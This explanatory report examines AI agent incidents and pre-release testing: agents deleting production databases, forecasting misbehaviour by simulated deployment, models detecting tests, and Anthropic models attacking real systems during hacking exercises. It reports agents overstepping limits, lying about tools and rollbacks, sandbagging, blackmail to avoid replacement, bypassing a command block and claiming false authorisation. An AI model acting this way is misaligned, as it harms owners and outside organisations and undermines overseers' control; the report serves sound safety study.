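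The command deleted everything on the list, including the platform's network and a database holding two and a half years of student work. The automated backups disappeared with it. AWS found a copy that Grigorev could not see in his account and restored it after 24 hours. One restored table had 1,943,200 rows. He had to buy a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his bill.

This case shows how resetting the environment between tasks can hide a danger created by an earlier step. If Grigorev had run the same command before the agent unpacked the archive, the command would have had no list of the live platform's resources to delete from. A test that began each cleanup task with a correct state file could therefore have scored the agent's proposal as a success.

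Grigorev stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. He moved the state file to shared storage, turned on deletion protection and set up backups that do not depend on the database. A program now restores a copy every night and checks that it works. He later told Rootly, in the interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, that he had also given the new site its own Terraform project. Both sites still share one AWS account, which he considers an acceptable compromise for someone working alone.

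The third case is the PocketOS deletion of April 2026, which began with a credential problem in staging. The agent found a token that Crane had created to manage web domains. Crane did not know that the token could also delete storage volumes. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup. Some customers had people arriving to collect cars and no record of their bookings, so Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. On 27 April Railway told Crane that it had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway has added the 48-hour delay to deletions through its programming interface and now delays the deletion of backups too. It also said it would make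 it more obvious what access each token gives.

All three owners got their data back, but each was wrong for a time about whether they could. Lemkin believed a false statement from the agent, Grigorev counted on backups that had vanished with the database, and Crane thought three months of records might be gone. The cases show how such losses happen, but not how often. They became public because their owners wrote about them, and nobody knows how many similar sessions ended without trouble.

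### Were these failures of permissions or of judgement?

Grigorev told Rootly that the fault lay with the process that let the agent reach production, not with Claude. He argued that filtering particular commands would not be enough, and described a post about an agent that was blocked from using a delete command and wrote a short program to do the same thing. An agent that has no way to reach production cannot delete anything there, whatever command or program it uses.

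The repairs support this view. Replit separated its databases, Railway delayed its deletions, and Grigorev protected his backups. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, observes that none of Grigorev's measures changed the agent itself. This is nearly right, except that he removed its permission to run Terraform commands. Crane reached a similar conclusion after PocketOS's agent broke the explicit safety rules it had been given. Crane wants tokens and programming interfaces to enforce such rules, instead of text that a model may not follow.

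Companies can also use this argument to protect their products. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon described an AWS outage in December 2025 as "user error" after engineers had let Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, make changes. Someone always granted the tool access, so the label would fit almost any such incident and leaves open whether the tool behaved sensibly.

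In two of the three cases, the agent acted against its instructions. Nobody had asked the PocketOS agent to delete anything, and its instructions ruled out unrequested destructive actions. A careful engineer with the same token would probably have asked first. Lemkin's agent ignored a direct order. The Grigorev case is more mixed. The agent gave good advice about separation, which the owner rejected, but the agent also unpacked a production state file into the working folder and then suggested destroying everything listed in it.

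The agents' apologies add little to this evidence. The Replit agent said it had "panicked", and the PocketOS agent listed the rules it had broken. A language model can write a plausible explanation for an action afterwards, whether or not it matches the actual cause. The Replit agent was also wrong about the rollback.

David Gerard, a critic of the AI industry, told Chandler that language models cannot tell true from false and that the guardrails around them are improvised afterwards. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, views agents more favourably but says their interpretation of a task can drift. If either is right, improving a system's judgement will not prevent every loss, which is a reason to restrict its access as well.

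A lasting loss happens only if the agent attempts a destructive action, its permissions allow it and nobody can undo the result. Suppose an agent attempts a destructive action in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, permissions block 99% of the attempts, and the owner can reverse half of the rest. A lasting loss then happens in 1 of every 200,000 tasks. Removing all access to production brings that rate to zero however badly the agent behaves, so the permission view is right that restricting access would have been the best way to prevent these three losses.

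But some agents have to change live systems to be useful. A company cannot remove the access these agents need, so the loss rate depends on their judgement and on the ability to undo their actions. Poor judgement can also expose a permission problem that had done no harm before, as when an agent went looking for credentials and found Crane's domain token in a file.

### What an evaluation should record

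When Crane reported the deletion, Railway's chief executive replied that it should not have been possible and added, "We have evals for this." Abdelwahab describes such tests for Railway's own agent, but PocketOS was using a different agent. Evaluators therefore have to state which agent, tools and permissions an evaluation of lasting consequences covers. They should also record at least four things that an ordinary success rate omits.

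Reversibility comes first because it determines how to interpret the other results. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes sorting agents' actions into reversibility classes. But a class assigned in advance is a prediction, and the owners' predictions were wrong in all three incidents. Testers can get better evidence by letting the agent delete something in a copy of the system, restoring it, and noting how long the restore takes and what is still missing. Grigorev's nightly restore provides similar evidence for a live database.

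*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state between tasks, found that none of the benchmarks it discussed on this point checked whether an agent had recorded a way to reverse its action. These benchmarks counted an irreversible payment, deletion or message as correct if it completed the task, even if the agent acted on information that later proved out of date.

Testers may also need to look at actions that appear harmless. In *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026), five models worked through 20,520 test episodes in which reading something could prevent the agent from making a change it needed to make later. An everyday example is a link that expires once somebody opens it. A test that checks only for writing and deleting would miss the damage.

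Testers can capture cumulative effects by running the same tasks with and without resets and reporting both results. They should also report the chance of at least one unrecoverable loss over a stated number of tasks. Estimating this chance takes a lot of testing, because tasks in a shared environment affect one another, so a whole sequence of tasks counts as a single independent trial. If 20 sequences of 100 tasks all finish without a loss, the true rate could still be as high as about 14% of sequences, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 sequences without a loss, or 30,000 tasks.

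The state an agent leaves behind includes changed files, new accounts, altered permissions and anything saved in its memory. Comparing the environment before and after a run will reveal much of this, but evaluators also need the log of actions, since an agent might overwrite a record and later restore it. The benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough* compares each logged change with an explicit list of what the agent may alter. It then reports how much unauthorised change occurred in runs that completed the task, all of which an ordinary score would count as clean.

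Finally, testers should record what keeps running after the agent stops. Lu (2026) explains in *Safe AI Evaluation* that an agent may have passed work to another agent, scheduled a task for later or started a program that continues by itself. Saved instructions and changed settings can also affect other programs after the run ends. Stopping the agent might itself trigger an action, if a program is set to respond when the agent's regular signal stops. Lu proposes keeping a record of everything the agent starts, stored where the agent can't access it, so that whoever shuts the agent down can first disable such triggers, then cancel the remaining work and withdraw the agent's access.

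A shutdown can stop only what the evaluators still control. If the agent has changed another organisation's system or sent information outside, they may be unable to reverse it, just as a company cannot recall open weights once people have downloaded them. A sandbox prevents these effects during a test, so the test cannot fully measure them. For example, testers can count the wrong invoices that an agent sends to simulated customers, but they cannot observe the harm to a real customer who pays one and then cannot afford the rent.

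## How well do tests before release predict behaviour after it?

Companies test a model before release partly to find out how it will behave afterwards. The results can be misleading for three main reasons. The tests may cover too few situations, so some failures never come up. They may contain the wrong mix of situations, such as many attacks and few ordinary requests, which makes failures look more or less common than they will be. The model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

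Running more tests of the same kind solves none of these problems, so even a low limit from the rule of three can be misleading.

In a study published in June 2026, OpenAI researchers forecast how often new models would misbehave and compared the forecasts with what happened after release. Their method usually predicted the direction of large changes correctly, but its estimates for the newest model were no better overall than assuming no change.

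### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between a model's results in tests before release and its performance in the real world. Part of the gap arises because benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to compare models, may not measure the abilities they are supposed to measure. In a multiple-choice test, for instance, a model can often pick the right answer by a shortcut that wouldn't help with a real problem. Experiments have also shown models performing worse in tests than in other settings, which researchers call sandbagging.

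A model can also do well on a benchmark and still have a serious fault. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores barely differed from those of more reliable models. Testers also cannot think of every input in advance. Other researchers got past models' safety training by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense.

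*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) explains the weakness of average scores with the example of a high jumper. Knowing that an athlete has cleared 85% of all attempts is little help in predicting whether they will clear a three-metre bar, but the result is predictable if we know their limit is two metres. Live tasks tend to be more complex and varied than test tasks, so average test scores may predict live performance poorly. AI systems also have uneven abilities, which makes it hard to guess which tasks will be too difficult.

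### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Before current chatbots, Google found a similar gap with a system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients to screen and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images away, and a result could take 10 weeks. According to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, the system was more than 90% accurate and could in principle give a result in under 10 minutes.

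Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied how nurses in 11 clinics used a deep learning system to screen patients for disease (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*). The nurses screened dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images for poor quality. Patients with rejected images had to visit a specialist on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. The system also had to upload each image, so a slow internet connection could hold up the queue. One nurse said the clinic had screened only 10 patients in two hours.

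The laboratory accuracy figure did not cover any of this. In response, the researchers changed the procedure around the model. Eye specialists began reviewing unreadable images alongside the patient's records, so that patients travelled only if they needed to (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

Later evidence on the system's accuracy has been good. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) evaluated it on 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. It detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked its results. The trial ended in March 2020, before the accounts of trouble in the clinics appeared, so those problems did not mean the model was inaccurate. But the trial excluded people whose eyes the nurses could not photograph, and specialists reviewed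 every image as a precaution.

*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined a random sample of 4,537 patients from more than 600,000 in live use. The system detected 97.0% of severe cases and correctly ruled out severe disease in 96.4% of the other patients. Google has licensed the model to partners in India and Thailand. *Google, Perceptra offer AI-powered diabetic retinopathy screening* (Nation Thailand, 2025) reports a plan to screen about a million people over ten years.

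Some other companies' systems have done worse. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* compared several in India and found that they detected between 60% and 98% of cases. They correctly cleared between 14% and 96% of healthy patients. At 14%, a system would wrongly flag 86 of every 100 healthy people.

Chatbots that give medical advice can also do worse in use than in testing. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that chatbots identified medical issues with 95% accuracy in the laboratory, but that the results were worse than those from a Google search when volunteers described the problems in their own way. The laboratory test did not involve users, just as the test of the eye-screening system did not cover conditions in the clinic.

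### Simulating a release with old conversations

One way to include real users in a test is to reuse what they have already written. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method with five steps:

1. The developer takes a random sample of recent live conversations, removes identifying information and cuts each one off after a message from the user.
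2. The candidate model, which the company is thinking of releasing, writes a new reply in place of the old model's.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. For each kind of misbehaviour, another model with fixed instructions, called a grader, counts the replies that show it. The developer freezes the resulting rates as the forecast.
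5. If the company releases the model, the same graders check its live conversations, and the developer compares the two sets of rates.

If 25 of 100,000 new replies in testing contain hateful content, the forecast is that the same rate will occur after release. Using the same grader before and after release makes the two rates comparable, but a match does not prove that either is right, because a grader that always missed half of the failures would halve both.

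Williams and colleagues tried this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from deployments of the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. The sample included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, OpenAI's coding agent and conversations with attached files, so the results apply to only part of the models' live use.

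The analysis of GPT-5.4 covered 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content or harm to vulnerable users, such as hate or encouraging delusions. The rest were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work the model had not done.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but the day before anyone on the team looked at the live results.

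### How accurate were the forecasts?

Across the launches, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the true rate was 10 per 100,000 replies, that would mean a forecast of 15 or about 7. The errors varied a great deal between categories, as these results for GPT-5.4 show (all rates are per 100,000 replies).

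| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in live use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. The forecast rate of this behaviour was 21 times too low. It implied a large improvement over GPT-5.2, but the rate tripled.

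Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, called Challenging Prompts, which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. They looked at cases where the live rate of a category had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Where both methods applied, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts.

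These 13 cases come from three launches and cover only disallowed content. Of the six cases the difficult prompts missed, three concerned extremism, where that test had found no failures in any of the models and so could not indicate a change. For changes smaller than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the difficult prompts in 9, both close to guessing.

The simulation also estimated GPT-5.4's rates better than the difficult prompts did in 6 of 9 categories, but the statistical evidence for this advantage is weak. With the forecasts registered before release, the difference could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.13). It was just significant in the final analysis (p = 0.047), but by then Williams and colleagues had seen the outcomes and corrected two errors in the data. Both corrections counted against their own method, and they advise against treating the final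 result as confirmation.

OpenAI's simulation did about as well overall as a much simpler forecast, which assumed that every rate would stay where it was under GPT-5.2. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

In 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate than assuming that nothing would change. It was more accurate in only 3 of the 9 more stable categories. A company does not know beforehand which categories will change, so it cannot rely on the simulation only where it works best. But it also needs warning of changes, which assuming no change can never provide. For example, the simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly.

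The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has been tested less. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that an audit of simulated replies would have detected it before that release. But it was fairly common, and it was the only new misalignment they knew of in the conversations they studied, so this one success gives little idea of how often the audit would miss something.

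### Why the forecasts went wrong

A forecast can be wrong because users start asking for different things or because the simulated environment differs from the live one. To separate these causes, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own live conversations. The model and the users' messages were the same as in live use, so only the environment could explain a large difference in the rates. To isolate the effect of changes in the conversations, the researchers also compared GPT-5.4's replies in its own live conversations with its replies in older ones from GPT-5.2's deployment.

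The test environment caused most of the largest errors, apparently including the one for calculator hacking. If it had matched live use perfectly, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main problem was the software that generated the replies, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT. They have since fixed this.

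The conversations themselves mattered less, which is encouraging because a developer can fix its own software but cannot know what people will ask next month. But all four models belonged to one series, and a product with substantially new abilities could change people's requests much more. Rates of misbehaviour also varied from week to week while the model stayed the same. For the typical category, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, although updates to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of it. Using only the most recent conversations might therefore improve the forecasts.

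The method also replaces only one reply in each conversation, so it cannot show how a user would respond to the new model, or whether an attacker would find a weakness after several attempts. Early trials with longer simulated conversations did not improve the estimates much. Like other tests with resets, the method also misses damage that builds up from task to task, because each replay starts afresh.

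### Can the model tell that it is a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's judgement, right or wrong, that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's ability to recognise a test from its tendency to consider whether it is being tested and act on the answer. A model could be able to recognise tests but seldom use that ability.

Researchers measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use by showing them a mixture of transcripts from both and asking which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. A score of 0.89 means that, given a random test and a random real conversation, the model rates the test as more test-like 89% of the time. The newest model scored highest in each of the three companies' model families that the researchers compared.

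Williams and colleagues ran a similar check on simulated conversations. They asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own work and also searched its written reasoning for signs of awareness:

| Source of the transcripts | Classed as a test when asked | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Reasoning concerned oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
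| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

GPT-5.2 also recognised 99 to 100% of the transcripts from ordinary tests of ability, such as programming and mathematics problems. It relied largely on obvious clues in their format, including exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py". The live conversations it mistook for tests often came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

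The 26.8% figure for scheming is easy to misread because it combines 15 tests of very different sizes. More than half of the transcripts came from one test, in which the model had a chance to sabotage a safety evaluation. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being tested in 44% of those transcripts, but the share was less than 5% for nearly all the other scheming tests.

Simulated conversations resemble live use much more closely than the other tests do. However, in this check GPT-5.2 continued conversations it had originally taken part in. In a real forecast, the candidate model would see earlier replies by its predecessor, which might look unfamiliar to it. Li and colleagues found that the model that wrote a transcript affected how much the transcript seemed like a test, even after another model had rewritten as many as nine of the final messages. They compared models from different companies,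 so the effect may be smaller between versions of the same model.

It is less clear how much evaluation awareness distorts results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour, and experiments in which models did behave differently. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Once the model seemed to know about the test, its good behaviour there was no longer strong evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, even without proof that it was hiding anything.

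### Simulating an agent's tools

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their next step depends on things outside the conversation. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and the results depend on files, websites and other programs that have changed since the original session. Connecting the candidate model to the live systems would make the test realistic, but an untested agent could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

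For example, a tester who replayed the PocketOS deletion session with a new model could delete a real database if the test sent the model's commands to Railway. If the commands did nothing, the model would get an unrealistic response and might behave differently from then on.

Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools. They used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, in which GPT-5.4 had been the agent. GPT-5.5, then the candidate, wrote new final turns, and a separate copy of GPT-5.4 supplied plausible results whenever GPT-5.5 tried to use a tool. This simulator had four aids:

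- the original session, so that it could return the same result for the same command
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, on which it could run commands safely
- a database of past commands and their results
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything.

To test how realistic the simulations were, the researchers showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and asked it to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulation 11.6% of the time without the four aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

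This is a big improvement, but the simulator and the judge were based on the same model, so they may share blind spots. Sessions can also look realistic but produce the wrong rate of misbehaviour, so the researchers had GPT-5.4 redo its own sessions with simulated tools. Its misbehaviour rates were similar to those in live use, and OpenAI describes them as "just about" within the margin of error. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

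Because these were staff sessions, the method could help a company assess a model before internal deployment as well as before release. But the researchers used only sessions for which they had a complete copy of the code. Work that depends on details of other organisations' systems, such as a hosting company's deletion rules, would be harder to reconstruct.

### Can outsiders make the same forecasts?

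Outside researchers usually cannot see a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to have their conversations published in exchange for free use of ChatGPT. The researchers had newer models rewrite the last reply in each of 100,000 of these conversations.

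Forecasts based on public data were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. The public-data forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave more in a given category. Outsiders also usually cannot see a model's private reasoning. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misalignment categories from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

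These averages include some large errors. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a very common failure from a very rare one, but often not accurate enough to show whether a new model is better than the last. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely related to agents, such as lying about tools. WildChat contains little agentic work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

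Companies do not share their private conversations, but researchers can use public data to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing alignment with invented scenarios, and the two methods gave the same order for 53 of the 55 pairs of models.

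This agreement could mean that everyday conversations reveal something about how a model behaves in high-stakes situations, or that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect everyday faults, such as making things up. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which explanation is right. They acknowledge that a judge made by OpenAI may favour OpenAI's models, although replacing it with another OpenAI model hardly changed the order.

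### Failures too rare to appear

Like any test based on a random sample, simulation has difficulty with rare failures. OpenAI says that in these experiments the method could not measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume, a failure at that threshold would happen about 12,500 times a day.

If live data shows that a model falsely claims to have searched the web, the company can correct the habit, but it cannot undo a failure that helps someone make a weapon.

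Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations in which failures are likely, then correcting for the imbalance. Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million messages overall, but only in conversations about chemistry, which make up 1% of the total. Within those conversations, it occurs once in 100,000 messages. A million simulated replies from that group should contain about 10 failures, and multiplying the group's failure rate by 1% gives the overall rate.

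Testing a new model on old conversations works only if the developer knows where to look and the conversations contain something that triggers the failure. If the new model can use a tool that its predecessor lacked, no earlier user will have asked for it. Testers then have to invent the situation, and GPT-5.2 identified almost every invented test in the study as a test.

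## What happens when a test reaches the real world?

A model can mistake real use for a test, as GPT-5.2 did in some of its live conversations. This kind of mistake caused damage in 2026, when models from several companies reached other organisations' live systems during hacking tests and some kept reasoning as if everything were staged.

A model's actual setting may differ from what the model takes it to be. Researchers cannot observe a model's beliefs directly, so they infer them from its written reasoning and its actions.

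| | The model treats the setting as real | The model treats the setting as simulated |
|---|---|---|
| The setting is simulated | The best guide to live behaviour, at no cost to outsiders | Hard to interpret: good behaviour may be limited to tests, and an attack may just be part of the exercise |
| The setting is real | Ordinary live use, in which the model knows that mistakes count | Real harm, possibly from a model that would not knowingly cause it |

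Evaluators would like to run simulations that models treat as real, because a reset can then clear away any damage. Real settings that models treat as simulated are the most dangerous combination, and simulated tests reveal little about how often it will occur. For a live task, the chance of harm is

*q × hₛ + (1 − q) × hᵣ*

where *q* is the chance that the model mistakes the live setting for a simulation, *hₛ* is how often it does harm when it makes that mistake, and *hᵣ* is how often it does harm when it treats the setting as real. Suppose a model never does harm knowingly, does harm in 30% of the tasks it takes for simulations, and makes that mistake once in 1,000 live tasks. It will then do harm about 300 times in a million live tasks.

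A simulated test can give some idea of *hₛ* and, if it is convincing enough, of *hᵣ*. It can't measure *q*, because a model that identifies the test as a simulation is correct.

The harm rate can be higher in testing or in live use. In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment on agentic misalignment, its term for AI agents that deliberately act against the organisation they work for. Claude Opus 4 had the chance to blackmail an executive at an invented company to avoid being replaced. It chose blackmail far more often when it stated that the scenario was real than when it stated that it was a test. Anthropic sorted the runs by what the model had written, so the model's belief may not have caused the difference. But if it did, tests that a model recognises will make it look safer than it is.

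In the hacking tests of 2026, models instead seemed more willing to cause harm when they believed nothing was real. This could be because a model that suspects its conduct is being tested behaves better, while a model in a hacking exercise treats every system it can reach as a fair target. Evaluators therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by adjusting every result in the same direction.

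### Anthropic's four incidents

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Anthropic then searched 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests and found three incidents, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth in transcripts the search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's alignment assessment of September 2026.

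All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a particular machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. The testing company Irregular had built the exercises. In each case Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet reachable, and neither company knew. The prompts also did not say which systems were in scope. The models ran without the production safeguards against cyberattacks, as is normal when testers want to measure what a model can do.

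| Model | What it did to real systems | How it treated signs that they were real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside organisation's machine, changed its settings and read one person's details | Assumed the machine belonged to the exercise and hardly ever questioned this |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a company's live application, took user records and, in at least one run, deleted an account | Recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise |
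| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package and used a security firm's leaked credentials to enter its database | Noticed some of the signs and explained them away |
| Internal research model | Broke into one outside system after scanning thousands | Wrongly concluded that the internet was a replica, but later recognised a real company and stopped |

Two of the models turned to outside systems after losing their assigned target. The Opus 4.6 version had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the harness prevented this, and it tried to quit seven more times during the run. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. Opus 4.7 still had its target but could not find the flag there. It came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one and attacked that company instead.

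Mythos 5 went to the greatest lengths, spending most of the run trying to get an account on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, so that it could publish its package there. It looked for a phone number to register with and for money to pay for one. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, which PyPI removed within an hour. Anthropic believes the systems all belonged to security firms that install new packages to check them.

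Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026. A model's training data ends before its release, so the correct date can look to the model like a future date.

Anthropic said in July that the organisations it could reach had not noticed the intrusions. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) reported that Irregular was still conducting its own investigation.

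### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which models don't act as people intend. It was arguably reasonable for the models to believe what they were told. The research model, the most recent of the three then known, had stopped on its own, which gave Anthropic some hope that more advanced models would respond better.

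By September Anthropic had concluded that the models also showed two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm. Anthropic said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' statements about what they believed.

A model can start with a reasonable belief and hold on to it for too long. Suppose it is 99% sure that it is in a simulation because the tester said so. If it then sees something ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, its estimate of the chance that the internet is real should rise from 1% to about 9%. A second independent clue of the same strength would raise it to 50%, and a third to 91%. Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions and saw many such clues.

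The research model avoided this conclusion by supposing that someone had copied the entire internet. A perfect copy would produce the same clues as the real internet, so no further clue could count against the idea. The model should instead have estimated how likely it was that anyone would build such a copy for a test.

Anthropic's evidence for biased reasoning came from several experiments. In one, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the run on its own and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies answered yes for 79% of the results, but during the run Mythos 5 had clearly treated only 1% as signs of the real internet. The gap was smaller for the research model while it was deliberating, at 66% against 31%.

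These gaps probably exaggerate the bias, because the separate copies had not seen the earlier conversation, in which the tester said there was no internet access. That statement would have made even an unbiased reader more inclined to think it was a simulation.

A second kind of experiment, called resampling, avoids this problem. Researchers went back to a point in the transcript, changed the evidence and let the model continue from there. When they strengthened the evidence that the setting was real just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing its package, the share of replays in which it said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. Its behavior changed much less, and it still took actions outside the sandbox about 45% of the time.

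Mythos 5 mostly stopped in replays where the results included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet. It never published the package by the original route in these replays, but in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to publish it. So it was not always indifferent to real harm, but it needed unusually explicit evidence.

Researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether it might be affecting real systems. It acknowledged this in up to 88% of its answers shortly after it chose its plan, but in only about 15% roughly 200 actions later. It admitted possible harm 27% of the time when the researchers described the question as private, compared with 13% otherwise. When it admitted some risk and they asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%.

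Part of the reason may be that Mythos 5 tends to continue what it has already started. A reminder to interact only with systems named in the task stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns came in between.

Anthropic also looked for signs of doubt in the model's internal activity, using tools that translate this activity into words. In 19% of the actions where Mythos 5 wrote about a simulation, one tool's output suggested that the setting was real. This tool can produce false statements, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. There is no good evidence that Mythos 5 was knowingly lying.

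The research model's decision to stop was less reassuring than it had seemed in July. When researchers replayed the run from the point where the model had recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had about a 94% chance of stopping within 500. But if the same reasoning kept leading it to continue, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is more likely.

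Opus 4.7 made a different mistake, which the table of beliefs does not capture. It correctly identified the company as real but wrongly treated its access to the system as authorised. When researchers asked about this, it claimed authorisation in 75% of its answers. When they then asked who had authorised it, it always acknowledged that nobody had.

The July and September explanations are compatible. Sealing the environment would have prevented all four incidents, however poor the models' judgement was. But even in a misconfigured test, Opus 4.7 could have chosen not to delete a real user's account. Better containment would likewise have prevented the loss of the databases, and better judgement would have helped when containment failed. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, with access to transcripts and staff.

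### What the replication can show

Four incidents are too few to estimate how often a model would behave like this, and Anthropic could hardly repeat them on the real internet, so it built a simulated version. It used an automated auditor, a model that invents the setting and simulates the systems and people in it. In this simulation, the only way to find the flag was to go outside the stated scope.

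Researchers counted how many runs included at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious code, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 did this in 82%, Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 12%. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 are newer than Mythos 5, so the results suggest an improvement, although the small difference between those two newer models could easily be due to chance.

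In every harmful run, the model had concluded that something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole setting as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it treated the computer systems as real but the people as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only when they stated that the setting was simulated.

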